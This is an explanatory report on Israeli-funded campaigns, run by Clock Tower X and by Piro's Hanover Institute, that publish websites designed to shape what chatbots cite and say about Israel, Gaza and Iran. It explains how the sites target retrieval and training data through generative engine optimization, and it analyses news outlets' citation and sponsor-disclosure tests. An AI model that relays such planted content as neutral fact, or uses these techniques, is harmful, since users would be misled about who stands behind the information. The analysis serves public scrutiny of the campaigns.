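# Did AI chatbots cite or repeat the Clock Tower X websites? The 2026 tests and the AI companies' responses

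## The campaign, its websites and how web pages reach a chatbot's answer

Clock Tower X is an American digital marketing firm led by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign for most of its length. Since the autumn of 2025 the firm has published articles on behalf of the State of Israel about Israel, Gaza and Iran, using a network of roughly ten websites. One purpose of the sites is to influence what AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say about those subjects. On 28 July 2026 Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, reported that the effort was worth $46.5 million and was working.

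The campaign could have "worked" in several ways. A chatbot may cite one of the sites, meaning that it shows the site to the user as a source. It may repeat a claim or framing found on the sites, with or without a link. The sites' text may also have entered the training data, the text from which a model learns before its release. Any of these can happen without the others, and a chatbot that cites a site might have given the same answer if the site had never existed.

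### The contract and its cost

Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the client. The ministry works through the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, which uses the French advertising group Havas, and Havas hired Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, broke the story in September 2025. It identified the ministry's chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, as the contact for the work.

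The arrangement is public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label the material they distribute. Clock Tower X registered on 18 September 2025 and described its task as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism.

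Most of the first contract concerned ordinary advertising. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that it required at least 100 original pieces a month in video, audio, graphics or text, another 5,000 variants of them, and 50 million paid impressions (appearances of an advertisement on someone's screen). Four fifths of the content had to suit young users of platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. Only one phrase concerned chatbots, which was that the firm would deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the phrase evidently refers to how chatbots frame a subject when people ask about it.

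The $46.5 million is the sum of three phases. The first contract paid $1.5 million a month for four months, to the end of December 2025, for a total of $6 million. A filing of 26 December 2025 introduced a figure of $9 million for the second phase. The contract for the third phase is dated 2 June 2026, and Clock Tower X (2026) filed it with the Justice Department five days later. It schedules seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from Havas Media Germany, the group's Frankfurt branch, for April through October 2026, for a total of $31.5 million.

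That sum counts the $6 million and the $9 million separately, which several accounts do not. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, and Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, both wrote that the December update expanded the contract from $6 million to $9 million. In April 2026, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* put Israel's payments to the firm so far at $9 million. If the $9 million replaced the $6 million, the total falls to $40.5 million. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* divided the $9 million into a $6 million lump sum and a $3 million advertising budget, which fits either reading.

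The $6 million and the $9 million were probably separate sums, so Drop Site's total is probably right, though this is an inference from the firm's receipts and not from the wording of the December contract. In May 2026, The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* reported, from a new FARA disclosure, that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas. The two sums add up to $15 million. If the $9 million had replaced the $6 million, the firm would have had $13.5 million after April's payment and $18 million after May's, and neither figure fits "over $15 million" as well. Drop Site's total also includes the payments for August, September and October, $13.5 million together, which were not yet due when Drop Site published.

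Much of the money went to things other than websites. All seven payments in the June schedule are labeled "Digital Advertising". The Intercept traced $13 million that Parscale's firm passed on to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies, which uses AI to hold text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. More than $500,000 bought advertisements through a subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. The Intercept gave no figure for the websites. The $46.5 million covers more than the effort to influence chatbots, and no separate cost for that effort has been published.

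### The websites

The Washington Examiner named eleven sites in March 2026. Each has its own name, design and subject, and at first glance looks like the work of an independent organization.

| Site | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| Allyvia | The US-Israeli alliance as a benefit to Americans |
| Paxpoint | Israel as a country that seeks peace and coexistence |
| Fact Signal | Pro-Israel fact-checking |
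| Justorium | Legal arguments in Israel's favor |
| Cognitura | "Research and education" on how radical groups recruit |
| Culturavia | Cultural and religious ties between the two countries |
| Econora | Trade and economic cooperation |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology and joint innovation |
| Compassion Pulse | Stories of the human cost of war, critical of Israel's enemies |
| Feeding You Fiction | Attacks on news coverage of Gaza, largely through video |
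| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran |

The articles are more partisan than the site names suggest. A Paxpoint page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in January argued that Hamas's disarmament must be non-negotiable in the second phase of any peace plan, and rejected the view that delaying reconstruction risks instability. On Justorium, Poulson found an article accusing Wikipedia's editors of coordinated bias against Israel. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), a Justorium article of 8 June, defended Israel's strikes on military targets in Iran as a necessary response to an Iranian missile attack. Shaw reported that within days of the first American and Israeli strikes of the war, which began in late February 2026, the sites carried articles in which Iranians celebrated the bombing as a step toward liberation.

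Clock Tower X filed the Justorium article with the Justice Department the day after it was published. The firm makes such filings often, and the FARA register has sixteen batches of its "informational materials" for July 2026 alone.

The disclosure required by law appears at the bottom of the page. Clock Tower X's *Israel’s Next Step* (2026), an Allyvia article on American military aid, labels its text as material "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and refers readers to the Department of Justice in Washington for more information. The same notice was on Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025), one of the earliest sites, in November 2025, and the Washington Examiner found a disclosure on all eleven sites. Parscale told the paper that the filings made the firm's commitment to transparency clear. A visitor who scrolls to the bottom can learn who paid for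 the material, but a chatbot's user may never visit the page.

Reports give the number of sites as nine, ten or eleven, partly because the network grew and partly because reporters counted different things. Early in 2026, Poulson listed nine "brands", made up of eight websites and a video channel, Allies for Peace. Adding the three websites missing from that list, Cognitura, Compassion Pulse and Truth About Iran, gives the Washington Examiner's eleven. Axios wrote of nine websites a month later without naming them all. The count drops to ten without Truth About Iran, the newest site, and to nine if the video-based Feeding You Fiction is also left out, though Axios may have excluded different sites.

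Few people read any of the sites, most of which average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to the Drop Site investigation (its opening is on the Quincy Institute's site as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*). Drop Site took the low traffic as a sign that the sites were intended for software. That fairly describes their main purpose, but The Intercept found that SparkFire's text messages often linked to them, so they were meant for human readers too.

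### Reports from September 2025 to July 2026

- September 2025: Responsible Statecraft reports the $6 million contract and its phrase about GPT framing. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) follows on the 30th.
- 6 October 2025: Shaw publishes the contract's monthly targets in the news outlet Sludge.
- Early 2026: Poulson reports the $9 million filing and lists the brands.
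- March 2026: The Washington Examiner names eleven sites. Parscale confirms to the paper that they are aimed at search engines and chatbots.
- 3 April 2026: Shaw describes the network's articles on the Iran war.
- Late April 2026: Axios explains how Parscale's team designed the sites for AI systems.
- 28 May 2026: The Intercept follows the money to Parscale's subcontractors.
- 14 July 2026: Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) relays an investigation by Time magazine into Parscale's paid network of influencers, and reports frustration in Jerusalem with the results.
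- 19 July 2026: Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of AI-written texts, media purchases and approaches to celebrities.
- 28 July 2026: Drop Site publishes its chatbot tests and its search of an archive used for training data. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) brings the findings to a wider audience two days later.

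### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A web page can reach a chatbot's answer through a live web search (retrieval) or through the model's training data. The two routes take different amounts of time and leave different evidence.

Suppose someone asks whether the United States should expand military cooperation with Israel. The system may answer from what the model has already learned, without directly using any web page. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more short queries, perhaps "benefits of US-Israel military cooperation", and sends them to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. Software then selects pages or excerpts and places them in the model's context, the text the model can read as it writes. The system may search again if the first results contain too little information. Finally, the model writes an answer, which the user sees with links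 to some of the pages. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) reconstructs this sequence from the companies' documentation. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all follow some version of it. Copilot sends its queries to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

Ranking matters a great deal in this process, and popularity with readers is only one factor that can affect it. A page that closely matches the query may rank well even if it has almost no readers, especially when few other pages address the question. Researchers call this shortage of pages a data void. A narrow question about the advantages of some form of US-Israeli cooperation is more likely to encounter a data void than a broad question about the war in Gaza, which thousands of news reports cover.

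When a chatbot retrieves web pages, its links show users which pages it offers as sources, but not how much each page contributed to the wording or what the answer would have been without it. The links also may not identify the sponsor. The excerpt that reaches the model may come from the middle of an article and omit the FARA notice at the end. As The Intercept pointed out, a user would have to obtain the sources, click through to one of Parscale's sites and scroll to the bottom to learn of the Israeli contract.

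Training begins long before anyone asks a question. Programs called crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find. Some belong to AI companies, while others supply public archives. The best known archive is Common Crawl, a non-profit collection that many AI developers use. Developers take text from such archives, remove duplicates and pages they judge to be poor or unsafe, and combine the rest with books, code and other material. The model then learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, with a small adjustment to its internal numbers after each batch. The trained model is a vast set of numbers, with no file of pages to look up.

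DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study of a pro-Russian network of news sites, described two files that website owners can use to help crawlers collect their pages. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, although they can ignore it. A sitemap lists the site's pages so that a crawler can collect them all quickly. DFRLab attributed the network's presence in Common Crawl partly to the way its owners had set up these files.

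An archived page can influence a model only if a developer uses that part of the archive for training, the page passes filtering, and its text has a lasting effect on the model despite the billions of other pages. That effect is more likely when many pages repeat the same claim. Users can't see any of this, because an answer from training doesn't come with a link to the page behind it, and the model has no reliable record of where it learned a claim.

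Companies can treat the two routes separately. OpenAI, for example, runs one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for pages that may appear in ChatGPT's search results and another, GPTBot, for text that it may use in developing models. A website's owner can allow one and block the other. A citation in ChatGPT therefore doesn't prove that the page was in OpenAI's training data, and ChatGPT may never cite a page that was.

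### Writing pages for chatbots

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of making web pages easy for chatbots to find, extract and cite. It grew out of search engine optimization, the older practice of raising a page's place in Google's results so that more people click on it. GEO aims to get a page's content into the chatbot's answer, so it favors passages that still make sense when extracted from the page, such as a heading that matches a likely question, a short summary, or a statistic with its source.

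There is some experimental support for GEO in a research paper cited by NoonPost and first released in 2023, which tested the techniques on about 10,000 queries. Adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page raised its visibility in the answers by up to about 40 percent, and by 37 percent in a trial on Perplexity. These figures measure how prominently a source features in an answer and provide little evidence about whether the answer's conclusion changes. They also come from the systems of that time.

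For this work Parscale uses Market Brew, a company that models how search engines and AI systems select content. His firm is an investor in it. The first contract already provided for Market Brew's software to raise the ranking of "relevant narratives". According to Axios, the team built an imitation AI platform, fed it the websites and checked whether it drew on them. Pages did best when they had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. These results could guide the writing, but success on the team's own platform did not establish that ChatGPT or Gemini would behave the same way.

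The published pages fit that recipe. A July article by Culturavia (2026) on Israel's Christians opens with its publication date, a table of contents and a list of "Key Takeaways", the first of which is that the country's Christian population has grown steadily. A Fact Signal page on Iran that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in March ends with numbered footnotes, including links to the Jerusalem Post and to a journal of the Middle East Forum, a pro-Israel think tank. Such footnotes make a page look like a reference work, whether or not its sources are balanced.

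The contract's phrase makes the campaign's intended route, training or retrieval, sound clearer than it is. Responsible Statecraft linked "GPT framing results" to the data on which models train, and Axios also supposed in its first report that the aim was to create new training material. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, later described retrieval to Axios. He said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that one can arrange information so that systems are "more likely to retrieve it when someone asks a question". The two aims call for different tests. An effect through retrieval can appear soon after a search engine indexes a page and vanish when the page drops in the rankings. An effect through training could appear only in models trained after the pages went online, and it would persist with web search switched off.

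## Which chatbots cited the sites, and did they name the sponsor?

Three news organizations tested whether chatbots cite the Clock Tower network. The Washington Examiner's test in March 2026 and Axios's in April produced no citations. Drop Site's test in July produced several, from Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. No published test shows ChatGPT or Claude citing any of the sites. Only Drop Site directly compared whether chatbots tell users who paid for a site.

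### The attempts in March and April

The Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites it had identified, and none of the three did. The paper reported this in one sentence and didn't give the prompts, the number of attempts, or whether the chatbots had searched the web each time, which they must do to cite anything. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told the paper that Claude's search results can vary from one occasion to the next.

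Because of that variation, a chatbot may sometimes cite the sites even if a tester's attempts produce no citation. If a chatbot cites one of the sites in 5 percent of its answers to relevant questions, ten attempts would produce no citation about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To rule out a rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need 59 attempts in a row without a citation. In practice the number is higher, because this calculation treats the attempts as independent, and a chatbot that gets the same question several times in one afternoon will often find the same pages. If the paper's reporters tried ten varied prompts on each chatbot, it is unlikely that any of the three was citing the network in a third of its relevant answers, but a rate of one in twenty is still quite possible.

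In late April, Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" and that popular AI systems were incorporating information from the sites into their responses, but it declined to release any data. The team had a commercial interest in saying so, as the $31.5 million contract followed less than six weeks later. It is also unclear what data the team had. Under the contract that the Washington Examiner described, the firm's work is evaluated by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, which is measured with opinion surveys rather than citation counts.

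The team's claim also covered more than citations, which makes it harder to check, because a chatbot can find the same information elsewhere. For example, one of Fact Signal's themes is that many countries designate Hamas as a terrorist organization. A chatbot could learn that from many government websites, so repeating it would not show that the chatbot had drawn on Fact Signal. Without the team's data, outsiders can't tell whether "incorporating" meant linking to the sites, using distinctive phrases from them or just agreeing with them.

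In its own check, Axios searched on ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, and ChatGPT cited none of them. ChatGPT can rewrite a question before it searches, so the search engine may never have received the site's wording, which should have helped because search engines favor pages that closely match the query. A small website also competes with most of the world's news organizations on Israel and Hamas, so one failed search there is weak evidence about narrower subjects.

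On 19 July, nine days before Drop Site's report, Ynetnews summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation and wrote that "AI bots" had at times shared links to Allyvia. The sentence before it is about Claude and ChatGPT, so "AI bots" most naturally means chatbots. But the campaign also has its own bots, and The Intercept (2026) found that SparkFire's text messages often linked to the network too. Ynetnews could have meant either kind of bot, and it named no chatbot and gave no prompt, so its report can't count as a test result.

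### Drop Site's questions in July

In its best-known test, Drop Site asked Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose and lists its sources, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity answered only "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Drop Site added that Copilot "similarly cited Parscale's websites", but did not make clear whether Copilot was answering the same question. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the report, does not make this clear either.

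The question suited Allyvia very well because the site exists to argue that the alliance benefits Americans. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) mentions one of its articles, "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel". A search for the benefits of something tends to return pages that list benefits, and advocates write most of those pages. Critics of American military support for Israel are more likely to write about its cost, its legality or its effects in Gaza, so their pages match the query less closely.

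People do ask questions in this form, so the result is realistic. But the network had about as good a chance on this question as it was ever going to get, so the result can't be generalized to questions where its sites compete with the main news organizations and human rights groups.

According to NoonPost, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity also listed sites from the network among their sources when Drop Site asked about the benefits of technological cooperation between the United States and Israel. NoonPost did not give the exact prompt or name the sites. Innovascope, which covers Israeli technology, and Econora, which covers trade and economic cooperation, closely match the subject, and Allyvia also promotes technology partnerships. The question was again about benefits, a subject on which a data void is likely.

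The evidence that Gemini cited the sites is thinner than for Perplexity and Copilot. The passages of Drop Site's report that other outlets repeated name only Perplexity and Copilot, and YAC News counted "at least two commercial chatbots". The claim about Gemini comes from NoonPost's summary. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the rest of NoonPost's account of these tests agrees with Drop Site's own wording, apart from a small difference over whether Allyvia was the top source or one of the top sources.

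Neither question was about Gaza, although Drop Site's headline was. In the Quincy Institute's copy of the report, the headline reads that Israel is paying to train chatbots "How to Talk About Gaza", followed by "It's Working." The citations Drop Site documented concern American military and technological ties with Israel, which are politically important but much less contested online than the conduct of the war. Of the citation tests whose subject is known, only Axios' search concerned the conflict with Hamas, and it found nothing.

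The table compares the published tests. The last row shows whether the chatbot disclosed the Israeli connection, because the prompt itself named the site.

| Test | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, March (prompts not published) | No citation | No citation | No citation | No test reported | No test reported |
| Axios, April (Israel and Hamas, in one site's language) | No citation | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |
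| Drop Site, July (is closer military cooperation beneficial to the US?) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Cited network sites, possibly for another question | Cited Allyvia as top source |
| Drop Site, July (benefits of technological cooperation) | Not reported | Not reported | Cited network sites | Cited network sites | Cited network sites |
| Drop Site, July (latest news from Paxpoint.org) | Disclosed Israeli link | Disclosed Israeli link | Disclosed Israeli link | No disclosure | No disclosure |

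The Washington Examiner didn't say how many trials it ran, Axios described a single search, and NoonPost gave no number of trials for any of Drop Site's questions. The cells marked "not reported" probably include both questions that were never asked and results that were left out. Drop Site used all five chatbots for its Paxpoint question, so it may well have asked ChatGPT and Claude the cooperation questions too, found no network sites among their sources and not mentioned it. If so, those results would strengthen the case that the two chatbots rarely cite the network.

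### Why the results changed between spring and summer

The March, April and July tests don't establish that the campaign began to succeed only after April. Most of the positive results came from Perplexity and Copilot, and no one reported testing either of them in the spring, so they may have been citing the sites all along.

Gemini is the only chatbot with a negative result in March and a positive one in July. The change could reflect real progress by the campaign, because the network had grown by hundreds of pages since the start of the Iran war and search engines had had four more months to index them. A difference in the questions could explain it equally well. In March the reporters were writing about a campaign to build support for the war in Iran, and if they asked Gemini about that war, the sites had to compete with heavy news coverage. In July Drop Site asked about the benefits of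 technological cooperation. Separating these explanations would have required asking the same questions in both months.

The number of attempts matters for positive results too. If a chatbot cites the network in 5 percent of its answers, a reporter who tries 20 different questions has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one citation. Publishing only the exchange that worked is honest, because it proves the chatbot can cite the site. But a reader who sees only that exchange can't tell whether the chatbot cites Allyvia nearly every time or only occasionally.

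Drop Site went further. Citing disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis, it wrote that Parscale's work for Israel was "increasingly likely" to shape the answers that tens of millions of Americans get from chatbots. Part of that analysis was about training data, not citations. Showing an increase in citations would require citation rates from at least two dates, and the published tests don't provide a rate for any date.

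The tests do show that by July 2026 the sites were indexed, their pages could outrank other sources on some questions, and at least one major AI product listed a site run for a foreign government first among its sources on a question about American foreign policy. In March, nobody outside the campaign had shown any of this.

### Asking about Paxpoint by name

To test whether chatbots recognize the sponsor, Drop Site asked them for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, which presents Israel as a country seeking peace. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged the site as part of an Israeli influence operation, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

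This test was easier than it may seem, because a chatbot asked about a named site will usually search for that name, and by late July such a search could turn up news coverage as well as Paxpoint's own articles. The Washington Examiner had listed Paxpoint in March among the sites run on behalf of Israel, and Axios had described it in April as the work of Parscale's team. A chatbot could have learned of the Israeli connection from this coverage, from the notice at the foot of Paxpoint's pages, or in training. The published results don't show which of these happened with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

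A question about military cooperation doesn't give a chatbot this help, because the user doesn't mention Allyvia and the chatbot searches for pages about military cooperation. If Allyvia comes up, it is one source among several, and the chatbot has to check who runs it without being asked. A chatbot could therefore pass the Paxpoint test every time and still cite Allyvia without mentioning Israel.

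Someone who asks whether military cooperation is a good idea needs the disclosure more, because they have no reason to think that an Israeli government contractor will influence the answer. Someone who asks for the latest news from Paxpoint has at least heard of the site and may be checking up on it.

Only one published case shows whether a chatbot named the sponsor when it cited one of the sites unprompted. YAC News noted that Perplexity's answer on military cooperation gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for Allyvia. The answer was just the word "Yes" with the source's name and link, and "allyvia.org" could belong to any think tank or charity. For the technology question, no account mentions whether Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity identified the sponsor. Gemini's answer would be the most interesting, because only Gemini both cited the network unprompted and recognized Paxpoint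 when asked.

Perplexity and Copilot cited the sites and also failed the easier disclosure test. The other companies' systems may give more weight to who is behind a source, which would make them less likely to cite the network and more likely to identify it. But Gemini also cited the network, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The pattern could also be chance, since the tests covered only five chatbots and, as far as the accounts show, one answer from each. NoonPost wrote that disclosure varied "from one session to another", but its only example is the difference between chatbots in the Paxpoint test. Nobody has published repeated sessions with the same chatbot, so it is unknown whether Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would always flag the site, or whether Perplexity and Copilot never would.

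### How the notice gets lost

All the network's sites carry the notice FARA requires, so a chatbot that doesn't name the sponsor either never received the notice or left it out of its answer.

The notice can be lost at several points before the model starts to write. Software that prepares web pages for a search index or a language model often strips out text that repeats on every page of a site, such as menus and contact details, and it can remove a legal notice in the footer along with them. The remaining text may still be too long to use in full, especially when the system draws on ten pages at once. Many systems therefore divide each page into passages, score each one for how closely it matches the query, and give the model only the highest-scoring ones. If the question is about military cooperation, a line about Clock Tower X and the Department of Justice scores far lower than a passage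 about the benefits of joint missile defense, because it has almost nothing in common with the question.

An article by Allyvia (2025) about a fire at a church in Jenin does not name the sponsor in its text, so a model could receive the whole article, including the headline, without the sponsor's name. The closing paragraph presents the arson as a message to a vulnerable Christian community and describes how families and clergy respond to repeated incidents. The site's own material comes after that paragraph, starting with its slogan about strengthening the alliance between the two countries.

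In May, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an email sent on 22 April from an Allyvia address under the name "The Truth about Iran", which also carried the notice. Email recipients get the whole message, including the notice, even if few people read that far, whereas a chatbot's user gets the chatbot's own sentences, based on whichever parts of the page the software selected.

Even when the notice reaches the model, the model may leave it out. Chatbots write short answers, and a model tends to treat a source's ownership as a minor detail unless its developers have trained or instructed it otherwise. In the Paxpoint test, Perplexity and Copilot could have either never received the notice or received it and left it out. Logs of the text each model received would show which happened, but users can't see that text, and none of the published tests includes it.

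A chatbot that identifies Allyvia's sponsor from the site's footer can mention it in the answer, label the link or cite another source instead. The published tests recorded only whether the chatbot flagged the connection, not how prominently.

### Parscale's defense

When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the sites in March, he replied that the paper had not uncovered anything, since the sites were "explicitly disclosed in our FARA filings". He rejected the term "foreign influence campaign" and described the work as correcting false claims by Iran. He said it is "ethical and critical" to make sure that search engines and AI systems have accurate information.

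Parscale used the same defense in July, after Vice President JD Vance complained on Joe Rogan's podcast of a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the Trump administration's negotiations with Iran. In the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*, Parscale denied having attacked the administration and said everything he had created and done was "publicly disclosed through the FARA process". He said this about two weeks before Drop Site published its tests, so he was not responding to them.

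The defense holds up well as a description of the paperwork. The firm registered, its contracts are public, it files its articles with the Justice Department, and the notice is on the sites. In an otherwise critical article, the Washington Examiner granted that Parscale and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents. Some governments have used front groups in the United States without registering anyone.

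But the filings help only people who look for them. The register is a separate government database that stores each firm's material in numbered batches. In the batch of 9 August, social media posts by Allyvia (2026) appear as screenshots from a scheduling program. A journalist can use these records, but someone who has just read a one-word answer from Perplexity has no reason to look for them, and a chatbot searching for pages about military cooperation is unlikely to find them.

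The notice on the sites is closer to the reader, and Parscale shares responsibility with Perplexity and Microsoft for its absence from the chatbots' answers. The two companies built the systems that failed to mention the sponsor, and Parscale has no control over what those systems show. But he does control the pages, which his team designed so that AI systems would extract their contents. Chatbots are likely to extract the "Key Takeaways" at the top of Culturavia's article on Israel's Christians, for example, and would also extract a line there naming the State of Israel. The team put the notice in the footer. That is a common place for legal notices and is not evidence of an intention to hide the sponsor, but the team wrote the claims in a form that suits chatbots and did not do the same for the disclosure.

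FARA requires a "conspicuous" statement in the material itself. Congress passed the law in 1938, when the material was a pamphlet or a film and recipients could see the label themselves. Whether a footer is conspicuous when the main intended reader is software is a legal question that these tests can't settle. But the Paxpoint result still weakens Parscale's argument in practice, because two of the five chatbots relayed news from one of his sites without the sponsor disclosure he relies on to justify it, even though the user had asked about that site by name.

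### Since July

No retest of the Clock Tower sites appears to have been published after 28 July 2026. The new tests in August concern another Israeli-funded website, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) also concerns that website. Accounts of Parscale's network continued to use Drop Site's results. When YAC News covered the subject again on 2 October, it opened with the same one-word answer from Perplexity, which was by then more than two months old.

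The summary at the top of the YAC News article states that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT "have cited the material", referring to the combined output of both campaigns. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT had cited Allyvia or Paxpoint, but its citations were of the Hanover Institute, and no published test has found it citing either.

The sites kept publishing after Drop Site's report. Allyvia's posts in the August filing include some from 7 August, ten days after the report, and Israel's schedule of payments to the firm ran until October. One of the posts told readers to "follow the money trail" behind organizations that campaign against Israel.

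## Tests of the Hanover Institute, a second Israeli-funded website

Most of the chatbot testing after Drop Site's report concerned the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website. A different contractor, the small New York media and advertising company Piro Inc., created it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, again with Havas as the intermediary. On 14 August 2026, Politico reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity had cited Hanover's articles. A week later Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, reported that it had tried similar questions on three chatbots and found no such citations.

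The two campaigns have separate contracts, contractors and sums, but they share a client and an intermediary. NoonPost dates Piro's registration as a foreign agent to 2 June 2026, the same day as Clock Tower X's third contract. Clock Tower X's first contract mentioned "GPT conversations", while Piro's filings describe informational materials for the American public and don't mention chatbots.

### The site and its makers

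Hanover published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, cites the Guardian's count of more than 560,000 words, almost 354,000 of them published on 12 and 13 August. No report names an author. Software probably wrote most of them. For *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Responsible Statecraft ran twelve randomly chosen articles through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. It flagged eleven with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports a similar result from another detector, Pangram, which classed three articles as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies. Detectors make mistakes, but Hanover also published 73 long reports in two days, which would be hard to explain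 otherwise.

A few pages carry earlier dates. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), for example, is dated 25 June and marked as updated on 6 August. NoonPost inferred from such dates that the site existed before the August burst. But a page's date doesn't prove that the public could read it then, and most accounts put the launch in early August.

Nearly every title is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" or "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" The answer appears directly below the title, in a form that is easy to extract. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) answers that no court has entered a verdict, and then counts zero trials and zero convictions. Whether a court has ruled is a narrower question than the one in the title, since a crime can occur long before any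 ruling. The Guardian found the same point about verdicts in 20 of the 124 reports.

The articles are more neutral in tone than most of those in the Clock Tower network. They cite the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, and some contradict the Israeli government. Responsible Statecraft found one that called foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that theory. The sourcing is less broad than it looks, because a single 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook pages accounts for 454 citations across 88 reports, according to Wullman.

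Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", a form of GEO. According to NoonPost, Piro identifies the websites that models rely on, picks target questions, publishes articles to match them, measures how often chatbots cite those articles, and revises the articles. For Hanover, Piro used tools from Res, a Seattle company whose website, res.ai, has the slogan "Get recommended by AI". Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that Res's website had hosted a copy of Hanover's homepage, and that the copy disappeared after Politico asked about it. Hanover's website has an llms.txt file, which makes a site's contents easier for language models to read.

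Res advertises that about 70 articles over six weeks raised the share of test questions on which chatbots cited a client, a cybersecurity company, from 14 to 75 percent. Res measured this itself. The same method would probably achieve much less for Hanover, because far more publishers compete to answer questions about Gaza than about a cybersecurity product.

The site cost far less than Parscale's campaign. 404 Media found two invoices, one dated 30 April for $900,000 and one from June for a further $100,000 for two months' work. NoonPost treats the $100,000 as part of the $900,000. Even the higher total, $1 million, is about 2 percent of the $46.5 million that Drop Site attributed to Clock Tower X. The larger invoice also covers audience research, scriptwriting and distribution on social media, so the website itself may have cost much less.

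### Who ran the tests that Politico reported?

Accounts differ on who ran the ChatGPT and Perplexity tests in Politico's report. Midlane, who wrote Novara's article, attributed them to Piro. NoonPost, CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) and Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza* attributed them to Politico. Politis wrote of "tests cited by the publication", which is consistent with either account.

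Politico very probably ran the tests. The three outlets that credit it were summarizing the same article, so they aren't independent sources, but one reader is more likely to have misunderstood the article than three. Piro also had little reason to supply such results. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's task was to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record, and the quoted parts of his statement don't mention chatbots. Midlane's version would be an easy mistake to make, because Piro sells citation measurement.

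Who ran the tests affects how much weight they deserve. If Piro had run them, they would be a contractor's evidence of its own success, like the claim by Parscale's team that AI systems were incorporating its material. A reporter has less reason than a contractor to keep trying questions until one produces a citation, but still has some reason if they are looking for a story.

### The prompts and the results

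Politico asked neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli military, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. NoonPost reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover repeatedly, but that Politico did not publish a citation rate across a large number of questions or sessions. None of the accounts quotes a prompt. According to Politis, Politico cautioned that the citations did not prove that the models had trained on the material or that the campaign had influenced their answers overall.

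The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli daily, asked Perplexity, "Is the IDF the most moral army?" Midlane reports that Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover in its answer. The prompt is almost identical to the title of a Hanover article, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", so it gave the site close to the best possible chance of being cited. But people do ask this question, because Israeli politicians often make the claim. Midlane doesn't say whether "relied heavily" means that Perplexity listed Hanover several times or that it took much of its wording from the article.

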